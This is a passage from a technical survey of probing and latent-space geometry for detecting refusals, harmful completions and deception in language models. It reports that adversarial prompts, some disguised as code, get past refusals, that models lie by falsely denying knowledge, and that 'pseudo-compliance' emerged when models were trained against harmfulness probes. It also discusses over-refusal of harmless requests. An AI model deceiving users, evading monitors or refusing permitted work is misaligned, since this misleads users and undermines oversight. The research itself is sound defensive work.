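The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better-separated clusters. It would be close to zero in the two-feature example, since the noisy first feature dominates both a and b. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports silhouette scores in the full 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. States grouped by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, scored 0.45 at best. Within a task, states grouped by whether the request was wrongly refused or answered scored 0.17. A linear probe could identify the task with 99% accuracy from the sixth layer onwards, so a probe can separate groups almost perfectly even when their silhouette score is well below 1. The 0.17 shows that refusal behaviour forms looser clusters than the task does, but a probe might still detect it reliably.

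### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

A detector gives each completion a score, such as a projection or the difference between two distances, and flags those above a threshold. AUROC measures the quality of the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, AUROC depends only on Cohen's d:

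AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A d of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.64, a d of 1 gives 0.76, a d of 2 gives 0.92 and a d of 4 gives 0.998.

This formula works well on real hidden states. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared factual and hallucinated text in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Projecting hidden states onto the mean difference gave values of d between 1.2 and 1.6, for which the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87. The measured AUROCs covered the same range, even though statistical tests rejected normality in every case. The mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, so a direction can explain little of the variance and still separate two groups fairly well.

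AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful completions are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of harmful completions and wrongly flags 10% of refusals. With equal numbers of each, 90% of the flagged responses are harmful. With the 14 harmful completions and 226 refusals in Xu's test set, only about 36% would be.

The precision-recall curve captures this effect. It plots precision, the share of flagged examples that are truly positive, against recall, the share of positives that the detector flags, as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, AUPRC, has a chance level equal to the share of positives in the data. Xu's detector had an AUROC of 0.960 and an AUPRC of 0.587. Only 14 of the 240 examples were positive, so chance level was 0.058 and the detector's AUPRC was about ten times that. On a balanced test set, where chance level is 0.5, the same AUPRC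 would be barely better than guessing. With only 14 positives, a few examples could change the AUPRC considerably.

Plain accuracy is harder to interpret on unbalanced data. Xu's detector classified 88.3% of the test responses correctly, while a rule that called every response a refusal would have scored 94.2%.

### Three linear probes

A linear probe scores a hidden state h as w · h + b, where w is a direction and b sets the threshold. The three common types differ in how w is chosen.

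Difference in means uses the mean difference δ itself, so a refusal direction is already a probe of this type. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) rescales the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This gives less weight to directions in which the states vary for reasons unrelated to the label. Logistic regression models the probability that a state belongs to the positive group as 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)). It has no such formula for the weights, so it adjusts w and b step by step until the true labels are as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

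In the two-feature example, projecting onto the mean difference (4, 2) gives the following:

d = (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) / √(4² × 100 + 2² × 0.25) = 20 / 40.01 = 0.50

The AUROC is therefore about 0.64. LDA divides each component of the mean difference by that feature's variance, which gives w = (4/100, 2/0.25) = (0.04, 8). Along this direction, d is 4.02, the same as the Mahalanobis distance between the centroids, and the AUROC is about 0.998. The two directions are about 63 degrees apart. The mean difference points mostly along the noisy first feature because the centroids differ most there, while the LDA direction points almost entirely along the second.

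For Gaussian groups with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than LDA. This is because the best possible score is the log of the ratio between the two groups' probability densities at h. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that the squared terms in this log ratio cancel when the covariances match, leaving a linear score with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Logistic regression approaches the same direction given enough data. If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and a curved boundary can do better.

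The example also shows why removing a direction can be a misleading test of how much it contributes. When Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference from their hidden states, detection fell to chance. This does not establish that the mean difference carries the whole signal, because the same would happen in the two-feature example, where the projection onto the mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.64. Removing that direction gives both groups the same mean, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. The second feature loses its value too, because part of the mean difference lay along it.

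A direction that separates two groups well need not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between LDA and the mean difference, matching them for side effects on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, so it is an open question whether refusal follows the same pattern. The result makes sense because the mean difference captures how the groups differ as a whole, while the LDA direction is chosen to tell them apart. A refusal direction that controls behaviour strongly could therefore be a poor basis for measuring separation.

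### The cost of estimating a covariance

LDA has an advantage in the example because the covariance is known exactly. In practice a researcher must estimate it, and a model with 3,072 features has about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the error with a formula from random matrix theory, for independent features that all have a true variance of 1. With 20,000 examples, by this formula, the estimated variances along different directions range from 0.37 to 1.94. The inverse in the LDA formula then exaggerates differences along directions whose variance was underestimated.

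If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated variance in some directions is exactly zero and the inverse doesn't exist. This is the usual situation in refusal research: Arditi and colleagues had 128 prompts of each kind for models with thousands of features. A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple one that has equal variance in every direction:

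Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ_estimated + α v I

Here v is the average variance of a feature, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, while an α of 1 makes LDA the same as difference in means. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data. Too much shrinkage removes LDA's advantage. In the two-feature example, an α of 0.5 gives an AUROC of only about 0.69.

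Two studies of factual errors show that the ranking of the probes depends on the amount of data. In one, Lee and colleagues had roughly one to five training examples per feature. The average AUROC was 0.834 for projection onto the mean difference, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty. Rescaling the hidden states to equal variance in every direction before fitting the logistic regression reduced its AUROC to 0.790, probably because this amplified noise in the low-variance directions.

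Bhandari and colleagues had between 280 and 600 examples per feature, and LDA came first. They appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was right. Each probe has its own best layer here, chosen on the same validation questions:

| Model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
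| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training LDA on 20,000 examples instead of more than a million lowered its test AUROC by 0.054 in Llama and 0.033 in Qwen. Much of LDA's advantage also disappeared when the researchers ignored correlations between features and divided each feature only by its own variance. This simplification would make no difference in the two-feature example, because the features there are independent.

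A small neural network beat all three linear probes on these questions, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81. Some of its lead may come from the task, because the label depends on the combination of whether the answer is correct and which word follows it. A linear probe can detect that combination only if the model has already computed it.

Difference in means still has some advantages. On PopQA, a dataset of questions about obscure topics, the Qwen probe based on difference in means had an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.60 for LDA and 0.57 for the neural network. Its direction also changes less from sample to sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from two halves of the data, using English text on one model, and reports a cosine similarity of 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic regression weights.

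### Comparing probes with each other

The two logistic probes might give almost the same scores even though their cosine similarity is only 0.52. Suppose the two-feature example had a third feature with a standard deviation of 0.001 and no difference between the groups. Probes with weights (0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, −5) would have a cosine similarity of −0.92 but rank completions almost identically, because the third feature varies too little to change the scores much.

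Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that avoids this problem, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

covariance-weighted similarity of u and v = (uᵀ Σ v) / (√(uᵀ Σ u) √(vᵀ Σ v))

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test data, both groups combined. The formula multiplies by Σ, while Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse, because the formula compares probe weights instead of hidden states. The similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The two probes with opposite weights on the third feature have a similarity of almost exactly 1.

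Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on several kinds of truthful and untruthful text in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. They then compared each probe with one trained on the test domain. The covariance-weighted similarity between the two predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, where R² is the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.56. They attribute this difference to how unevenly hidden states vary. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so thousands of the weights in each probe had almost no influence on its scores but still affected the ordinary cosine.

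Ordinary cosine similarity can also overstate how similar two probes are. In the two-feature example, rotating the LDA direction 10 degrees towards the noisy first feature lowers its cosine similarity with the original only to 0.98, but it lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to about 0.85 and the covariance-weighted similarity to about 0.65.

The correlation between a probe's scores and a good probe's scores predicts performance almost linearly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived why this happens for balanced groups with normally distributed scores. If d is the transferred probe's separation on the test data, its AUROC is Φ(d / √2). When the best possible separation is large, the probe's similarity to the best probe is close to d / √(4 + d²). Both formulas rise steeply around zero and flatten as d grows, so plotting one against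 the other gives nearly a straight line. Across other layers, models and concepts, the R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted similarity and between 0.06 and 0.72 for ordinary cosine.

The theory may fit less well than it appears to. It applies only when the best possible separation is large. The reported values, all above 20, would meet this condition, but they are inflated because the researchers calculated them on training data with fewer examples than features. A true separation of 20 standard deviations would mean that the groups essentially never overlap. The observed straight-line relationship doesn't depend on these values, but it can't be used to predict transfer without labels, because the reference probe requires labelled data from the test domain.

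Another limitation applies to refusal directions, because the R² fell to 0.79 when the researchers used difference-in-means probes. The ordinary cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between refusal categories are therefore hard to convert into detection performance. Their directions hardly changed between samples, so unstable weights are not the main problem. But a moderate angle between two directions could correspond to nearly identical scores or to very different ones, depending on how the hidden states vary along the part that differs. Testing a probe from one category on another, as Son and colleagues did with knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, is a more direct way to find out which is the case than measuring the angle.

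## Refused requests compared with harmful completions

A refusal and a harmful completion can follow the same kind of request and differ only in whether the model complies. If distance from refusals in latent space reflects the harm in a request, harmful requests that the model answers should lie close to the ones it refuses. If distance reflects the decision to refuse, those answered requests should lie far from the refused ones, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses should lie close to them. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones can't distinguish these explanations, because harm and refusal always occur together in that comparison.

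### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues added the two mismatched groups, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones. They used plain instructions without any adversarial wording, and chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. For each mismatched request they computed a score at every layer:

score = similarity to the refused harmful centroid − similarity to the accepted harmless centroid

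Accepted harmful requests grouped with other harmful requests at the last instruction token and with other accepted requests at the last template token. Refused harmless requests followed the same pattern, lying closer to the centroid of accepted harmless requests at the instruction token and closer to the centroid of refused harmful requests at the template token.

The harmfulness measurement depends on token position. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens around these two, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both mismatched groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. A measurement taken even one token later may therefore capture something other than harmfulness.

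They also raise an objection to their own reading of the template token. The model may accept some harmful requests because it mistakes them for harmless ones, and refuse some harmless requests because it mistakes them for harmful ones. The hidden states at the template token would then be grouped by whether the model judges a request harmful. Clustering can't rule this out, since the labels "harmful" and "harmless" come from the dataset and not from the model.

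Comparing directions doesn't rule it out either. The harmfulness direction is the harmful centroid minus the harmless centroid at the last instruction token. In Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues. The figure depends on the model and the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the similarity peaks around layer 12 and drops between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. (Their comparison of five model families nevertheless places Qwen among the models where the two directions are more entangled, which is hard to square with those numbers.)

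A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they represent different concepts if they were computed at different tokens. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token they used. They also computed a second harmfulness direction from the model's responses. In layer 12 of Qwen, its cosine similarity with the first harmfulness direction was 0.19, although both are supposed to represent the same concept. A model may represent one concept with different directions at different token positions.

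### The reply-inversion test

Steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary refusal rates can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after each request and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should then answer "Certainly", while "No" resembles a refusal.

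| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

These are the typical replies, and some individual cases went the other way. The harmfulness direction changed the answer in both rows, as expected if it represents the model's judgement of harm. It can't merely push the model towards agreement, because in the ordinary setting it makes the model refuse.

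The harmless row is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model also answered "No" before steering. In the harmful row, adding the direction should have left the answer as "Certainly" if the direction represented harm, but the model switched to "No", which denies that the request is harmful. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusal words whatever the question. When a reader asked what would happen without the forced choice, Zhao and colleagues expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

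This test only partly answers the objection about misjudged harm. It shows that the vector at the template token doesn't act as a judgement of harm when a researcher adds it, but not why the model accepted any particular harmful request. The model may still have misjudged the harm in some of those requests, although its hidden states at the last instruction token suggest that in many cases it did not.

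### Detecting harm without relying on refusal

If a model represents harm even in requests it accepts, a detector can read that representation directly. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its hidden state falls into at the last instruction token. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. A detector that flagged every request would score 100% on this test, but it would misclassify every harmless request. Latent Guard was especially good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

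The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. A monitor based on distance from refusals would presumably have degraded more, because a model fine-tuned this way rarely refuses.

Other work supports the claim that harm remains detectable in a model's hidden states when the model complies. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* trained small probes on hidden states from before the response in seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes reached accuracies of up to 99% in intermediate layers, and the features persisted when the model went on to comply. Some of this representation may predate refusal training. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions taken from late pretraining could steer the finished chat model, but only modestly, and directions taken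 from any stage after pretraining worked much better.

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured harm at the last token, not at the token where Zhao and colleagues found it. It projected that token's hidden state onto a separate harm direction for each layer, computed with linear discriminant analysis. For harmful prompts, the projection started near zero and rose steadily through the middle layers, while for harmless prompts it stayed roughly flat. A small classifier used the shape of this curve to detect harmful prompts. Across eight benchmarks, its average F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) was 84.7 in Qwen3-8B, 86.3 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 89.3 in OLMo2-7B. The best of four separate guard models scored 87.8.

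In a control that replaced the learned directions with random ones, the classifier still scored between 77 and 80 on the three models tested. The learned harm directions therefore add about nine points, and much of the remaining score comes from differences between harmful and harmless prompts that appear along almost any direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt also labelled prompts by whether they were harmful, not by how the model responded. Since models refuse most harmful prompts, refusal could explain part of the directions' success.

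Harm may also be less uniform than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In HERALD, the projection for adversarial prompts became noticeable around layer 7. The projection for social stereotypes became noticeable only around layer 19 and rose less steadily. The detector also performed worse than the best guard model on two moderation benchmarks, perhaps because the harm there depends more on context. A single harmfulness centroid would probably fit such cases badly.

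### Xu's comparison of responses

These studies used activations from the prompt, whereas Xu averaged activations over the first eight response tokens in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The 752 refusals and 47 harmful completions all followed adversarially altered harmful prompts, so the presence of harm in the request can't explain a gap between the two groups. However, the 47 requests that led to harmful completions may differ from the others in topic or severity.

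The signal-to-noise ratio between refusals and harmful completions peaked at 0.275, in layer 9. Two control comparisons with ordinary answers to harmless prompts peaked in the same layer, at 0.568 for refusals and 0.253 for harmful completions. Harmful completions were about as distinct from ordinary answers as from refusals. If early response states reflected only whether the model was complying, harmful completions should have been much closer to ordinary answers.

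The average nearest-neighbour distances from the test responses to the training groups at first seem to contradict the detector's results:

| Test responses | Reference group | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refusals | 1.326 |
| Harmless answers | Harmless answers | 2.897 |
| Harmful completions | Harmful completions | 2.976 |
| Harmful completions | Refusals | 2.911 |

On average, harmful completions lay slightly closer to refusals than to one another. The detector scored each response by its distance to refusals minus its distance to harmful completions, and still had an AUROC of 0.960 on the test set.

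The two results are compatible because AUROC compares the scores of the two groups and doesn't require the members of either group to be close to one another. The average score of a harmful completion was 2.911 − 2.976 = −0.065, almost on the boundary. A refusal lies only 1.326 from other refusals and evidently much farther from the 33 scattered harmful completions in the training set, so its score is much lower. The detector works mainly because harmful completions lie more than twice as far from refusals as refusals lie from one another, and whether harmful completions resemble each other matters less.

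A likely reason refusals are so tightly packed is their stock openings, which can make up most of the eight tokens averaged. If so, a refusal with an unusual opening could look like a harmful completion. The number of reference examples doesn't explain the tight packing, since there were 526 refusals and 527 harmless answers, and the harmless answers were twice as spread out.

False alarms were common at the threshold Xu used, consistent with the precision-recall area of only 0.587. The accuracy of 88.3% and F1 of 0.481 (on a scale from 0 to 1) together imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful completions in the test set but also flagged 27 of the 226 refusals, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false. This might be acceptable for a fast first filter if a slower check followed each alarm, but using the detector alone to block responses would stop many refusals.

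### The steering pilot

Xu also tested whether the gap influences behaviour. The steering vector was the refusal centroid minus the harmful-completion centroid in layer 9. Both centroids came from responses to harmful prompts, so the vector contains less of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests than a standard refusal direction does.

Xu added the vector while the model generated new responses to the 14 test prompts that had led to harmful completions. At a strength of 0.5, ten of the 14 became refusals and four remained harmful. At 1.5, nine became refusals, two became ambiguous and three remained harmful. None of 50 responses to harmless prompts changed category at 1.5.

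With 14 cases, the result at strength 1.5 is consistent with a success rate between about 50% and 95%, and the results at the two strengths differ by only one prompt. Xu chose 1.5 as the best setting on these same cases, which slightly inflates its measured success rate. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help, because adversarially altered prompts may be fragile, and any sufficiently large disturbance might have restored some refusals. The pilot gives modest support to the idea that layer 9 helps determine how the response continues.

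### Over-refusal

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request. *Refuse without Refusal* traces many of these errors to wording that is only superficially risky, as in "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The study split safety responses into a refusal statement and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone reduced over-refusal and preserved safety, which suggests that models learn to associate the refusal statement with risky-looking words.

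Over-refusal is the hard case for distance from refusals because the response is a refusal and the request contains no harm. By Zhao and colleagues' account, such a request should lie near refused harmful ones at the end of the template. Whether it does depends on how far refusing shifts a harmless request, as well as on the direction of the shift. Measured from the centroid of answered harmless requests, the average over-refused request is nearer the refusal centroid only if:

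length of its shift × cosine similarity with the refusal direction > half the distance between the two centroids

With the cosine similarity of about 0.1 that Joad and colleagues reported, over-refused requests would have to shift by five times the distance between the centroids to reach the harmful side. These requests therefore almost certainly lay on the harmless side, which is difficult to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' clusters. The disagreement may come from the methods, since the two groups used different prompts and models and Zhao and colleagues scored similarity differently.

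*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* offers a more detailed comparison. Its main dataset applies tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis to ordinary, sensitive or harmful text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the study computed one direction from 75 refusals of harmful requests and another from 48 over-refusals, subtracting answered harmless requests in both cases. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. At that angle, the shift would have to be about 1.2 times the distance between the centroids, but the shifts within individual tasks were noticeably shorter than the shift for harmful requests.

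In a larger dataset of twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals, the similarity was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. The needed shift fell to about three-quarters of the distance in Llama and just over half in Gemma. The claim that over-refusal has its own direction is therefore much better supported in Llama than in Gemma, though even in Llama the figures depend heavily on the prompts.

Part of the difference from Joad and colleagues' 0.1 may come from what counts as harmless. In this study, a request to translate a dangerous question counts as harmless because translation is a harmless task. The text still contains dangerous material, which a model's hidden states probably reflect. An over-refused request of this kind resembles a refused harmful request in content as well as in outcome.

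Llama's representations separated more clearly by task (silhouette score 0.45) than by refusal within a task (0.17), so refusal accounts for little of the overall geometry. The task score was similar in Gemma and higher in Qwen2.5-7B (0.55), and the within-task score was far lower in all three models. Over-refused translation requests so lie among other translation requests rather than in a shared refusal region with over-refused requests from other tasks. At layer 12 of Llama, refused and answered requests within a task were about half as far apart as two different tasks.

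All 48 over-refusals in the first dataset came from sentiment analysis and translation, while the answered requests also included other tasks. Pooling the tasks makes the refused and answered groups look farther apart than they are within any one task, because some of the distance is between tasks. A probe's accuracy can be misleading for a similar reason. A probe trained to distinguish over-refusals from harmful refusals was almost perfect from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* attributes this early accuracy to differences in wording and in the source datasets.

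Removing the latent-space direction associated with refusing harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 65% to 20%. It also reduced over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, from 55% to 25%, so the direction contributes to over-refusal too, though somewhat less. An intervention fitted to each task eliminated over-refusals and left 30% of harmful requests refused. It was more selective, but it still removed many refusals of harmful requests.

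### When harm and refusal come apart

Reading refusal at the end of the prompt works best when the model's decision is already settled there. Chua and colleagues took adversarially altered prompts that had produced harmful completions and projected their hidden states onto the harmfulness and refusal directions. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the results varied with the kind of alteration. One kind had a high projection on harmfulness and a low one on refusal, a pattern Latent Guard can exploit. Another had a negative projection on harmfulness and a positive one on refusal, but the model complied anyway. Prompts disguised as computer code were low on both and lay close to harmless prompts.

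The second pattern shows that a high projection on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. A monitor that measured closeness to refusals would have wrongly predicted a refusal. The pattern differed in Qwen2.5-7B, where the first two kinds had moderate to high projections on both directions.

Measurements on response tokens detected some of the harmfulness that measurements on the prompt missed. Responses to the first two kinds of altered prompt lay close to responses to plain harmful prompts along the directions that Chua and colleagues computed from response tokens. Responses to the code prompts separated from harmless ones but projected less strongly. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. They may be right, but they measured each category at the token where its signal was strongest, which exaggerates how much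 more the response tokens reveal. Text about a dangerous subject will also produce hidden states about that subject, whether or not the model evaluates the text as harmful.

They then tested whether the gap mattered in practice by fine-tuning models so that harmful requests activated both directions together. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt from 43% to 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced it to 16%, but raised wrongful refusals on one benchmark from 11% to 24%. Coupling the directions lowered wrongful refusals to 3.5%. The coupling method also penalised changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts, which could explain part of that advantage. The success rate of code prompts fell only from 35% to 29%, as one would expect if the model hardly represented their harm in the first place.

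The language of a request can also separate harm from refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models fail to act on harm they represent when a request is in a language with little training data. The study uses the score along one direction to measure whether harm is decodable, and steers with the same direction to test whether that information changes refusal. The direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction the same way, but this study calls the result a "harmfulness direction". The token position and the grouping of the prompts are therefore a better guide to what a vector measures than its name.

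If a request's hidden state at the end of the chat template is close to those of refused requests, that is evidence that the model will decline it. It is weaker evidence that the request is harmful, because harmless requests that the model refuses can also be close. A large distance is no evidence of safety, since harmful requests that the model accepts can have hidden states similar to those of ordinary requests. A monitor can judge harm better from the hidden state at the last instruction token. When a prompt's harm isn't detectable there, the monitor has to wait for the response.

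## Refusals compared with deceptive completions

A deceptive completion usually answers the question. If a model represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but writes "Sydney", it has answered as fully as if it had written "Canberra". Refusals are separated from answers in latent space because declining is a different behaviour from answering. Lies and honest replies are both answers, so distance from refusals may not distinguish between them.

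No published study seems to have measured deceptive completions against a refusal centroid, so any test of this argument is indirect. The argument assumes that lies take the form of answers, and that whatever distinguishes a lie from an honest answer doesn't shift the hidden state towards or away from refusals. Xu's results are a reason for caution, because harmful completions are also answers, yet they were about as distinct from ordinary answers as from refusals.

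The direction of the shift matters more than its size. Let R be the distance between the centroid of honest answers and the refusal centroid. Suppose lying shifts the average hidden state by a length ℓ, at an angle θ to the line from honest answers to refusals. Then:

distance from the average lie to the refusal centroid = √(R² − 2Rℓ cos θ + ℓ²)

If the shift is 0.3R long and perpendicular to that line, the average lie is only 4% farther from refusals than the average honest answer, even if a probe along the shift could tell lies from honest answers almost perfectly. If the cosine between the shift and the direction toward refusals were 0.5, a shift of the same length would put the average lie 11% nearer to refusals than the average honest answer. With a cosine of −0.5, it would be 18% farther away. The argument holds if the shift is roughly perpendicular, but nobody appears to have reported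 this angle.

### Lies that take the form of refusals

A completion can be both a refusal and deceptive. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists feigned ignorance as a kind of refusal behaviour, giving the example of a model that says it is drawing a blank when asked about the basic principles of evolution. If the model does represent those principles, its reply is also deceptive. A researcher who used this list to label refusals would average some deceptive completions into the refusal centroid.

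*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the opposite mixture, "pseudo-compliance", in which a response appears to fulfil a harmful request but, like a refusal, contains no usable instructions. Pseudo-compliance was one of the behaviours that emerged when the researchers trained models against continually updated probes for harmfulness, while explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses.

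Ordinary refusals probably contain few lies about ability. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), most models gave ethical reasons for refusing and seldom cited inability. Three older models, including Llama-3.1-8B, mostly gave no reason.

False denials of knowledge are common in one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. The model sees a hazardous multiple-choice question and has to say only whether it knows the answer. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model has shown it knows. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) counted 139 such lies by Llama-3.3-70B, of which 125 were denials. Of its 2,000 honest replies, 135 were denials. Flagging every denial as a lie would therefore give an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's hidden states.

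Deception probes trained on other lies did far worse than this simple rule. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of these probes and tested them on this dataset in Mistral-Small-24B. Probes that read the response had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. They may have learned to associate lying with confident assertion, which would make a denial look honest. A probe trained on part of the same dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95, but it could have achieved most of that by recognising denials.

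To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies with the same wording. In Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly "I do not know the answer." Directions computed from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on these replies than the best random directions. One of the role-play directions, built from roles that deny knowledge, had flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials.

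They had more success with a "knowledge direction". They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, then subtracted the average hidden state for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The table gives the direction's AUROC on identically worded denials and the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. In Gemma, only the opening sentence of the denials was identical.

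| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is clear in two models and marginal in Qwen. Gemma's data included only 34 lies, too few to support a conclusion. Even where the direction separates lies from honest denials, it may partly reflect differences between the questions, because the two sets of replies answered different ones.

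Distance from a refusal centroid would probably separate true from false denials about as well as the role-play directions did. Both kinds of denial share wording with refusals for lack of knowledge, so both should lie near those refusals, and any difference between the two kinds would depend on whether the model knows the answer. This is an inference from the role-play results, since Al Zami and colleagues did not measure distance from refusals.

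### Refusal and confabulation

The closest direct comparison is between refusals and confabulations. Kazei trained a logistic probe at each layer to predict, from the last prompt token, whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. He compared its accuracy with that of classifiers given only features of the prompt, such as the question's words, the year it mentioned, its subject and its expected difficulty. A probe that detected only the type of question would not beat these classifiers.

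| Model | Best layer | Margin over the best prompt-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | +7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | +16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | +2.2 points |

In Qwen, the probe was 89.4% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.944. In Llama, the probe's margin was within the variation between test samples. Llama failed 487 questions about events after its training data ended, and 475 of those failures were refusals, so the date in the question probably predicted most of its refusals and the probe could add little.

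Llama's margin was larger on two other question sets, at 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier one, because here the probe was separating refusals from all other answers, including correct ones, in samples with equal numbers of each. They show that Llama's hidden states differ between refusals and answers, and that the small margin on the original questions was a poor indicator of this.

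The labels for Qwen's responses are less certain than the accuracy suggests. A stronger model with web search classified 38 of Qwen's 147 refusals as wrong answers. Some of them do make false claims, such as that the United States had no Attorney General in February 2025. With the stronger model's labels, the probe's lead over a classifier based on the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9.

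Kazei also compared the probe's direction with the direction from one centroid to the other, for refusals and confabulations. In Qwen's last layer, the angle between the two directions was 63 degrees, a cosine similarity of about 0.46. The difference between the centroids lay almost entirely in the two dimensions where the hidden states varied most, and the confabulations were especially spread out along those dimensions. The probe gave them less weight, much as linear discriminant analysis would.

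When the directions were converted into word scores, the probe's direction gave high scores to forms of "as", the first word of Qwen's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". The centroid difference also gave high scores to words such as "current" and "presently". The distance between these centroids therefore partly reflects whether a question is about recent events.

Kazei fitted an axis to separate Qwen's refusals from its correct answers in layer 18. The wrong answers (confabulations), which he had left out of the fit, fell between the two on this axis, so they were closer to refusals than the correct answers were. This contradicts what the argument about lies would predict. But the topic alone might explain the wrong answers' position, since all of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, as did 61% of its wrong answers and only 40% of its correct ones.

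Correct and wrong answers were otherwise hard to tell apart in Qwen. A probe for correctness beat the best prompt-only classifier by only 2.4 points, and did slightly worse than it on obscure questions. In Llama, the probe's margin was about 21 points on PopQA and 18 on TriviaQA, even after Kazei removed the refusals. Qwen roughly fits the pattern in which correct and wrong answers separate from refusals but not from each other, while in Llama they also separate from each other.

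### Steering between refusal and confabulation

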